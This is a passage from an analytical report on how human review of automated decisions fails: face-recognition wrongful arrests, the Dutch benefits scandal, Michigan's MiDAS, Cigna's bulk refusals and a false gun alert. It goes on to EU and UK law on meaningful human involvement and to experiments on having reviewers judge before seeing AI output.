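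A 93% score measures how similar the software rates two images, not the probability that they show the same person. The original complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), named a statewide system that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, although the amended complaint no longer identifies the system the sergeant used. If one in a million images of other people scored 93% or more, a database of that size would contain nearly 40 such images, and it might not contain an image of the real culprit.

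According to the suit, the investigating officer received one name and one score. The sergeant allegedly did not mention how many candidates the search had returned, how they had scored, or how poor the image was. The other scores matter because a 93% match would be much less impressive if the next candidate had scored 92%.

The officer did compare the faces. Dillon remembers the officer saying on the phone, while looking at both images, "I'm convinced it was you." But lookalikes easily convince people, as they did most participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

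Other evidence pointed away from Dillon. The restaurant's manager had told the officer that the suspect was a regular customer, which is unlikely for someone who lives five hours away. Dillon said on the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose, which the officer could have looked for in the footage. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This is fairly weak evidence, since not every road has a reader and Dillon could have used another car. The manager's remark was more important, and the officer could have checked older footage for the same man. Dillon's lawyers believe that the officer never did so, and never asked McDonald's for records of the suspect's order.

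The police also showed the manager six photographs, including Dillon's, and she wrote that she was "100% percent sure" he was the man. According to a police report described in Action News Jax's *AI, Wrong Guy*, two witnesses picked Dillon, but the suit mentions only the manager. Even two identifications would not have been independent of the software, which had picked Dillon because he looked like the culprit. Police normally choose the other photographs in a lineup to resemble their suspect, so Dillon was likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, whether or not he was guilty.

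Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 80% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man for reasons unrelated to his face, witnesses in a fair six-photo lineup will pick him at most about one time in six, so an identification multiplies the odds of guilt by almost five. But if software chose the innocent man for his resemblance to the culprit, witnesses might pick him 60% of the time, and an identification would multiply the odds by only 1.3. An officer who still treats it as strong evidence is counting the resemblance twice, once in the software's match and again in the witness's choice.

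The officer applied for an arrest warrant on 31 July 2024, more than seven months after receiving the match. According to the suit, the application cited the match and the lineup but left out Dillon's denial, the licence plate results and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Police arrested Dillon on 26 August and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

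The sergeant, the officer, the prosecutors and the judge all had a chance to stop the case. But if the suit is right about the application, the judge never saw the evidence in Dillon's favour. Adding reviewers gives little protection when each sees only what the previous one passed on.

The agencies blame one another. Jacksonville Beach police told Action News Jax that only the state attorney's office decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff said he would probably throw out anyone who told him a face recognition hit was enough for an arrest. Hipos and Yu (2026), in *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology*, report that both agencies declined to comment on the suit. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the statewide system, told them that the technology only provides leads and that the officer bears any liability. Dillon's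 amended suit no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

Jacksonville Beach already had a written policy that treated search results as leads and required the police to determine identity themselves. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could treat a photo lineup as meeting this requirement, because the policy did not define independent evidence.

The state attorney's office told Action News Jax that this was one of two cases it knew of in which the sheriff's face recognition software had helped identify the wrong suspect. The suspect in the other case, Jalil Richardson, was in North Carolina at the time of the crime.

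The suit lists similar cases from other states. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter than Williams, according to The New York Times. Three months later, officers arrested Angela Lipps of Tennessee at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota. In November 2026, a federal judge let a suit over another such arrest in Kentucky go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

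### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud or demanded that they repay large sums. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications from 0 to 1 for the risk that they were incorrect or fraudulent. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand.

These officials received no information about why an application had scored high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One factor in the model was citizenship, and applicants who were not Dutch citizens received higher scores. An official who had seen this reason could have recognised that it was not evidence of fraud.

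Suppose an application scores high largely because the mother is not a Dutch citizen. The official finds the childcare contract and invoices in order. If the official knew the reason for the score, they could discount it and approve the claim. Without knowing the reason, they might suspect that the software has detected something the documents don't show, and ask for more documents. The mother can't clear up the suspicion because nobody can tell her what raised the score.

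The Dutch officials knew that an application had scored high but had no way to check whether the score was justified. Withholding information from a reviewer is not always a mistake, as DWP's hidden referrals show.

Parents often had evidence such as contracts and proof of payment, but struggled to find out what the tax authority thought was missing. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead the authority to reclaim a whole year's benefit, which for some families meant tens of thousands of euros.

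In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published a report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The committee blamed ministers and officials, as well as parliament for passing the strict law and the administrative courts for years of upholding the tax authority's harsh application of it. The government accepted responsibility, promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and resigned in January 2021.

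The unexplained scores can account for only part of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, not because of a score. Reclaiming the whole benefit over a small mistake would have ruined families even if every score had come with a full explanation. The lack of explanations also doesn't show how often officials cleared a high-scoring application.

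### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Michigan is unusual because the state later rechecked two groups of unemployment fraud findings, one that software made alone and one that involved staff. The software, MiDAS, ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and reviewed cases from as early as 2007, according to Government Technology.

The state was under financial pressure when it adopted the system. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to a history by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Fraud findings could bring in a lot of money. According to testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, the penalty was four times the amount of the alleged fraud, and the state could take it from people's wages and tax refunds.

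In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how the MiDAS software could find fraud without anyone reviewing the case. It sent the claimant an online questionnaire and could make that finding if no answer came within ten days. Many recipients had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their accounts.

One of the agency's methods also made honest claims look false. The agency had quarterly wage figures and sometimes averaged them over the weeks of the quarter. Suppose someone earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other nine weeks. Averaging makes it look as if they earned $400 every week and hid it in nine of them. Their weekly pay records would show that they earned nothing in those nine weeks.

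Michigan reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. It then began reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

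Later counts cover more cases. The Maryland testimony reports an error rate of 85% for 40,195 findings made by the software alone. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018, IEEE Spectrum) reports an error rate of 44% for 22,589 findings with some human involvement.

| Findings of fraud | Number reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
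| Software alone, later count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, later count | 22,589 | 44% |

In both sets of figures, the error rate was about half as high when staff were involved. The figures include only cases that ended in a finding of fraud and leave out every case that staff looked at and dropped, so they don't show that staff caught half of the software's errors.

The state's figures are consistent with staff having caught most of the errors or none of them. Suppose staff received 100 cases as poor as the fully automated ones, 93 wrong and 7 right. If they confirmed all 7 real frauds and 6 of the wrong cases, about 46% of their findings would be wrong, although they had caught 87 of the 93 errors. Alternatively, staff may have received better cases, about half of them wrong, and confirmed every one without looking. To tell which happened, the agency would need to know how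 many cases staff dropped. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. For example, staff may have handled more of the cases in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire.

Staff may have caught some errors, but they missed thousands of wrong accusations. Averaged wages were a factor in about 4,950 of the findings that the agency had overturned by May 2017, or 72%. Staff who accepted those averages would have repeated the software's mistake even if they read the rest of the file carefully. The agency did not say what "some level of staff involvement" meant, so staff may not have had the weekly pay records, or may have had them and not checked them.

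An overturned finding of fraud does not always mean that the person was entitled to the money, since they may have been overpaid because of an honest mistake. The agency was also checking its own earlier work, which might have made it reluctant to admit errors, although it admitted a great many.

In response, the agency stopped making automated findings in August 2015 and left the decision to trained staff. By its own figures, nearly half of the staff-assisted findings it had reviewed were wrong, which gives some reason to doubt that this change was enough. Training and better wage data may have improved later decisions, but these reviews did not measure that. The people wrongly accused waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

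### Cigna's bulk refusals

The American health insurer Cigna has used a program called PxDx to compare the code for a test or procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis is not on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that procedure, the program marks the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signs off on it.

Based on company documents, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's doctors had used the system to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused about 121,000 claims.

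The doctors signed refusals in batches, so they may not have looked at each claim individually, even for 1.2 seconds. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 took about ten seconds. A doctor could not have opened a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, although a quick review can still be a real one, as in the Scottish breast screening study.

That file held the evidence that could have changed a decision. ProPublica describes a physician whose own doctor had ordered a vitamin D test for him. Cigna refused to pay, and an outside reviewer later overturned the refusal. One reversal does not show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, and many may have been correct under the patients' insurance terms.

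Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no AI and helps it pay doctors faster, and that nobody is denied care because the review takes place after treatment. But a patient may still have to pay the bill and may hesitate to have the same test again.

The company's description of the tool also leaves the doctor's role unclear. The doctor's signature added nothing to any claim that the codes were enough to settle, and any claim that needed medical judgement did not get it.

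Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge considered only whether the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged a student holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School. Reviewers correctly concluded within two minutes that there was no gun, but armed police came anyway.

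Under the official procedure, trained safety staff at the school district's central office look at each alert and then either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, they call the police. If they cancel it, nobody should take any further action. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

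| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The principal acted without knowing that the alert had been cancelled at least 11 minutes earlier. The state's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that a user who did this on a phone could miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after talking to police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

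By then officers had drawn their guns on the student. The school district says they were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If that was all they heard, they did not know that the report came from software or that three people had already rejected it, and they would reasonably have assumed that a witness had seen a gun.

The principal had made a second, independent check of the alert and reached the wrong conclusion. The safety staff had seen no gun. The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and movement of the student's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly past the fingers. A company spokesperson instead attributed the alert to the way light fell on the bag. A principal enlarging the same picture on a phone would see much the same shape. The principal also had strong reasons to be cautious, since people could die if a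 real gun went unreported.

The procedure had no way to resolve such a disagreement. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the schools and ten from the police. Any of them could start a police response with a phone call, and the safety staff could stop it only if everyone saw the cancellation. If each recipient had a separate 1% chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, at least one would do so after about 14% of cancelled alerts. The real chance must be much lower, because the software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and fewer than 1% of them had required police. But sending alerts to more people still increases the risk that someone will act on a false one.

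The school district said that the inspector general's report confirmed the district's own findings and that the district would adopt the recommendations. These included holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. The inspector general could not confirm that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, because the district provided no attendance records. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that police defended the officers' actions.

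### Sorting the failures

The cases differ in where the review broke down, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| Case | Main failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon | The officer did not follow up or pass on contrary evidence | Allegations in a lawsuit |
| Dutch benefits | Officials did not see why an application scored high | Amnesty International's investigation |
| Michigan, software alone | Nobody reviewed the finding | The state's own review |
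| Michigan, with staff | Staff probably relied on the same averaged wages as the software | Inference from the state's own review |
| Cigna | Doctors spent no time on the patient's file | Company documents reported by ProPublica |
| Baltimore County | Staff cancelled the alert, but the principal did not see the cancellation | School district's timeline and inspector general's report |

Any real review at Cigna would have required more time, but the officer in Dillon's case had more than seven months. The officer ordered the licence plate search, which could have strengthened the case against Dillon, and allegedly carried on as before when it did not. An organisation that checks only whether reviewers looked for further evidence would have counted this search in the officer's favour, so it also needs to check what reviewers did with the result.

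Giving reasons would have helped the Dutch officials more than the Cigna doctors. The reason for each PxDx refusal was simple, that the two codes did not match, but a doctor signing 50 refusals at once had no chance to consider whether that reason made sense for a particular patient. Reasons can also mislead if reviewers mistake them for evidence. Michigan staff who read that someone had undeclared wages in nine weeks would have had a clear reason to suspect fraud, but the claim about wages could still have been false.

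In Baltimore County, the official reviewers made the right decision, so better reviewers would have made no difference. An audit of their work would have recorded a correct override. An auditor would have found the problem only by checking whether anyone acted on the alert after the review.

A single case can also involve several failures. The investigating officer in Florida allegedly saw a score but not the other candidates, so Dillon's case involved missing information as well as neglected evidence. Even with an hour for each claim, a Cigna doctor might have approved every refusal if the company had discouraged disagreement.

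### Why known failures give no failure rate

These cases can't show how often human review fails, and even the number of known failures is uncertain. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes Dillon as one of 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way. Two days later, News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) cited his attorneys as putting the number at more than two dozen since 2019.

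It would also be unclear what to divide that number by. The statewide Florida system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to Dillon's original complaint, or about 96,000 a year. Dividing the 15 wrongful arrests across the country by the number of searches would make the risk look misleadingly small, because many searches produce no suspect and others produce one whom the police rule out. The relevant numbers are how many arrests followed a face match and how many of those people were innocent. New York's audit of police searches could not supply these either, because a match can be correct even if no supervisor reviewed it.

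Some failures take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, at the request of officers in Maryland in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Other possible failures may never be confirmed or ruled out. Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015, maintained that face recognition had misidentified him. According to Dillon's lawyers, Lynch could not get enough information about the search to challenge it.

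The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Dillon and Richardson could point out that they lived hundreds of miles from the crime. An innocent person who lives two streets away and was home alone that night would find it much harder to prove the software wrong. If such people plead guilty or lose at trial, their cases will look like successes for face recognition. Cases with unusually strong contrary evidence are therefore likely to be overrepresented among those that become public, which may make reviewers look more careless than they usually are.

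The same problem limits what one can learn about causes. Dillon's lawyers note that in more than half of the 15 known cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. There are good theoretical reasons to distrust such lineups, but one can't tell how much they add to the risk without also knowing how often police used a lineup after a correct match, and how often a witness saved an innocent person by picking nobody.

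Successful reviews rarely attract attention. A detective who drops a face match after noticing a scar has no reason to tell a newspaper, and the person in the photograph may never know. If staff in Baltimore County had cancelled the alert and the principal had seen the cancellation, it would have been one of thousands of alerts that led to nothing.

Complaints are a poor guide to how often decisions are wrong, even when everyone affected learns of the decision. According to ProPublica, when Cigna considered adding another test to PxDx, it expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a refusal. If an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and 5% of those patients appeal successfully, its records will contain 50 known errors, and the other 950 will look like correct refusals. Michigan could calculate an error rate because it rechecked thousands of findings instead of waiting for complaints.

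## What courts and regulators accept as human review

In several of these failures, a person had signed off on the decision, and European Union law makes it important whether that counts as a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them about as seriously. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

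An organisation can avoid these restrictions by giving a person some part in the decision, so it has an incentive to appoint a reviewer who does very little. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines they revised in 2018 that Article 22 still applies if someone routinely adopts the software's results without influencing the outcome. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

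### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached its result. SCHUFA explained its methods only in outline. It argued that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

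In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated it, would not have to explain it because it had not decided anything. The ruling did not ban credit scores but left the German court to decide whether national law validly allowed them.

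"Draws strongly" is a test of influence, but the evidence in this case was a form of agreement rate. The German court had found that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Suppose lenders refuse 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. If loan officers who never saw the scores would have refused 95 of the same people because of their debts and income, the scores changed very few decisions. If they would have refused only 40, the scores changed more than half. A court that sees only the 98 refusals can't tell how many decisions the scores changed.

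Uber removed several drivers from its platform for suspected fraud, which its software had helped to detect. Uber said that its own staff had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam disagreed, and found that the human involvement had been little more than "a purely symbolic act". Staff at an office in Kraków had decided the cases of drivers in Britain and Portugal without first hearing their side.

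The court required Uber to show that its review team made a real difference, not just that the team existed, and Uber failed to do so. Talking to a driver could have provided evidence that the software lacked, such as an innocent reason for an odd series of trips.

### The AI Act and awareness of bias

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight that apply before anything has gone wrong. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret an output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

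Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, delayed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the whole group of rules to which they belong. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which should include most software that reads medical scans.

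Many security and fraud alerts will remain outside these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use, but the law's entry for it exempts software for detecting financial fraud. Software used only for cybersecurity also does not count as a safety component. A welfare agency that uses AI to decide who qualifies for benefits would have to comply, while a bank that uses it to stop suspicious payments generally would not.

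Article 14 has a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from the rule as disproportionate. Both people start with the candidate the software chose, so their checks are not independent of it. Suppose each would wrongly accept a close lookalike 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept the wrong person 9% of the time. If the same lookalikes fool them both, the figure could be as high as 30%.

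Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires awareness of automation bias but does too little about its causes. The Act expressly gives this duty to the supplier, who controls the screen design and the instructions. But the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, which controls workload, training and working conditions. The Act also classifies systems as high-risk without considering whether their design encourages over-reliance. A supplier might therefore think that a warning in the manual is enough.

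Such a warning might not work, since wrong advice misled even physicians with AI training in the trial that Sánchez describes. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that actually make the bias less likely. They also think organisations using AI should have to raise awareness of the bias, because the training and support required by Article 26 would otherwise leave out a risk important enough to be named in the Act.

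A duty to prevent automation bias could also lead suppliers to overcorrect. They might design systems to express doubt about every output, so that reviewers override too often. This would reduce the supplier's legal risk, but the extra mistakes would harm the organisation and the people it judges.

Proving a violation would be hard. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision can rarely show that bias influenced the reviewer, and that re-running a workplace's decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had been told about the bias and how long they spent on each case. Time records can show that an approval took only one second, but they are less useful for slower reviews.

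Experts may also disagree about what the right decision was. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a supplier defines hiring software as unfair if it selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. A reviewer who approves the list may be deferring to the software, or may reasonably think that a difference of one candidate proves nothing.

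Technical standards could specify what suppliers must do about automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. The others were still in development, so they could still address automation bias in this way.

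### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

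The Act allows most solely automated decisions but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Nominal review therefore has milder consequences than in the EU. A British lender whose staff approve every score without reading it has not necessarily made an unlawful decision, but it owes its customers these protections. Customers who believe a person has already considered their case may not know to ask for them.

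The Act does not define "meaningful" in any detail, so its meaning depends largely on the regulator. In its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the software's recommendation and to consider all the input data as well as other factors. It also expects them to have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. Of all the standards here, the "mystery shopping" tests in the ICO's audit guidance come closest to measuring whether reviewers catch the software's errors, but guidance does not bind a court.

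DWP's review of advance payment requests would probably meet much of this standard, because the staff who decide do not know which requests the model referred. A court would still have to ask whether staff had enough time and information to judge each request.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

American courts have addressed the question through the law on arrests. In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in Kentucky after face recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the Florence Police Department, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to the suit, Kilmer relied solely on the match, although the department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

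On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith of the federal court for eastern Kentucky refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech reports that Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. For now, Meredith refused to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights.

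This ruling came at an early stage, when a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court has not found that Kilmer did what the suit describes. He can still contest the facts and may raise immunity again. One trial judge's decision also does not bind other courts.

If other courts adopt the reasoning, its effect will depend largely on what they accept as corroboration. A detective might offer a witness's choice from a photo lineup, which has the same weakness as in Robert Dillon's case. A bank record placing the suspect at the counter would be much better, because it doesn't depend on his face.

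In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court had already set a similar requirement for judges. They could consider a risk score at sentencing, but had to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence. A judge can still decide on the basis of the score and find supporting factors afterwards. Neither case helps a customer when a private American merchant refuses their order, because the constitutional rights involved apply only against the government.

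### What each test would catch

These legal tests overlap with the five senses of independence, but none covers them all.

| Test | Senses it examines | Evidence of a real review |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment | Influence | Lenders often depart from what the score suggests |
| Uber appeal ruling | Influence and information | Staff made a real difference and heard the driver |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Authority, and awareness of influence | System design, training and records of use |
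| UK Act, with ICO guidance | Influence, information and authority | Reviewers' reasons and records, possibly test cases |
| *Osorio v. Kilmer* | Information | Evidence beyond the match, which the judge issuing the warrant also saw |

None of these standards requires reviewers to reach a judgement before they see the software's output, and only the ICO's suggested test cases examine error correlation. The analyst in the invented fraud case, who made the same mistake as the model without being swayed by its score, would satisfy most of them. Only a requirement to find further evidence, or to hear from the customer, would have exposed the mistake.

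### Green's objection to oversight rules

A more basic objection is that people may be unable to provide the oversight these rules call for. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores used in criminal justice and in Allegheny County. Green concludes that most of the research suggests people cannot reliably perform this oversight.

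If that is right, the rules may do more harm than having no rule. A government that would hesitate to let faulty software decide who gets a benefit can feel justified in adopting it once an official has to approve each decision. The official misses most of the errors, but the software appears safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic process had approved it. In Green's view, an agency should not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even if it adds a human reviewer. Green does not want to ban government algorithms or let software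 decide alone.

Defenders of human discretion value it for more than catching errors. They argue that policies have vague and conflicting goals and that no rule can anticipate every situation, so someone has to be able to recognise when a case is different. Green sets out this argument, drawing on work by Lipsky and Zacka about officials who apply public policy to individuals. Binns argues that treating people as individuals requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics or context. On this view, a benefits officer who hears why a claimant missed a deadline does something worthwhile even if the officer is no better than the software at spotting fraud. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act might reflect a similar choice to accept some human mistakes so that people keep making the decisions.

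This is a good reason to have people make decisions, but it doesn't justify nominal review. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds exercises no discretion. The argument also supports giving officials time to hear people out, which costs far more than adding an approval button.

Defenders can also cite the field studies in Colorado and Allegheny, where workers who had evidence besides the score used their discretion well. Green's conclusion about the research may therefore be too pessimistic for some workplaces. But neither study shows that reviewers reliably catch serious errors in a score.

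The effect of an oversight rule depends largely on what the government would do without it. Suppose software would wrongly flag 1,000 people for fraud and reviewers would catch half of these errors, about the same share that Bono's security analysts caught among wrongly cleared emails. If the government would have used the software anyway, the rule spares 500 people. But if it adopted the software only because the rule made it seem safe, the other 500 face false accusations from a system it would otherwise have rejected. A fair comparison must also count the mistakes that staff make without software.

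The SCHUFA and Uber rulings partly address Green's concern, because they stop organisations from gaining a legal benefit from a reviewer who makes no real difference. But a court can do this only after someone sues, and the Uber drivers had to appeal before they won. Green wants an agency to prove beforehand that its reviewers can do the job. The agency could test them on old cases with known answers, and count how many of the software's errors they catch and how many correct outputs they overturn.

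## Tests of ways to make review more independent

If an agency finds in tests that its reviewers miss many of the software's errors, it can try changing how they work. Researchers have tested several such changes. A good trial measures how reviewers treat correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

### Judging before seeing the output

An organisation can hide the output until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, then show the output and let the reviewer revise that judgement. This makes the review independent in the sense that the first judgement comes before the reviewer sees the output, and it should reduce anchoring.

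*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of having reviewers record a provisional diagnosis before seeing an AI's results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, and the other eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the results from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, and those who judged first reported 65%.

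Comparing findings just below and just above the cutoff gives a rough measure of the triangle's influence, because findings that score 59% and 61% should be much alike. Radiologists who saw the results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 percentage points. Among those who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%, a rise of 15 points. They seldom changed a diagnosis after seeing a triangle, so most of their rise must come from differences in the findings themselves. The gap between the two rises, about 13 points, is therefore an estimate of the triangle's effect on the first group.

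The radiologists who judged first were misled slightly less often when the AI was wrong, but also benefited slightly less when it was right. On findings where experts usually agree, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

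The radiologists who judged first also rarely revised, changing only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Based on the published rates of accuracy and agreement, the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements, so these radiologists would have been more accurate if they had revised more often. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

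People in other studies revised far more often. Radiologists in the German screening programme accepted 48% of the alerts that contradicted them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people recorded an answer and their confidence in it before seeing an AI's answer. When the answers differed, they switched 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% if they had been most confident. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had recorded a judgement two weeks earlier but still moved, on average, about halfway to the AI's number.

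Experiments have produced different results on how much judging first protects people from wrong advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked laypeople to judge whether defendants were guilty. Wrong AI assessments reduced their accuracy, particularly if they saw the assessment before judging. Agudo and colleagues describe a similar result by Buçinca and colleagues in a task about the ingredients of meals. In that task, people who judged first still followed some of the wrong advice.

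Pesapane and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from having six breast radiologists judge mammograms before seeing the AI's category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers shifted the AI's category by one step on 30% of the mammograms. Radiologists followed the wrong category in 36% of cases when they saw it before judging, and gave up a correct answer for it in 34% when they had judged first.

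Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's output seems to add only modest time. Both groups of veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image. In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, versus 631 for those who saw the AI's analysis first. The greater drawback may be lower accuracy when the AI is very good, since clinicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

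Hiding a score also achieves less if the queue contains only cases that software flagged. Mixing in random cases, as DWP does, means reviewers spend time on some that the software did not flag.

### Warnings about errors

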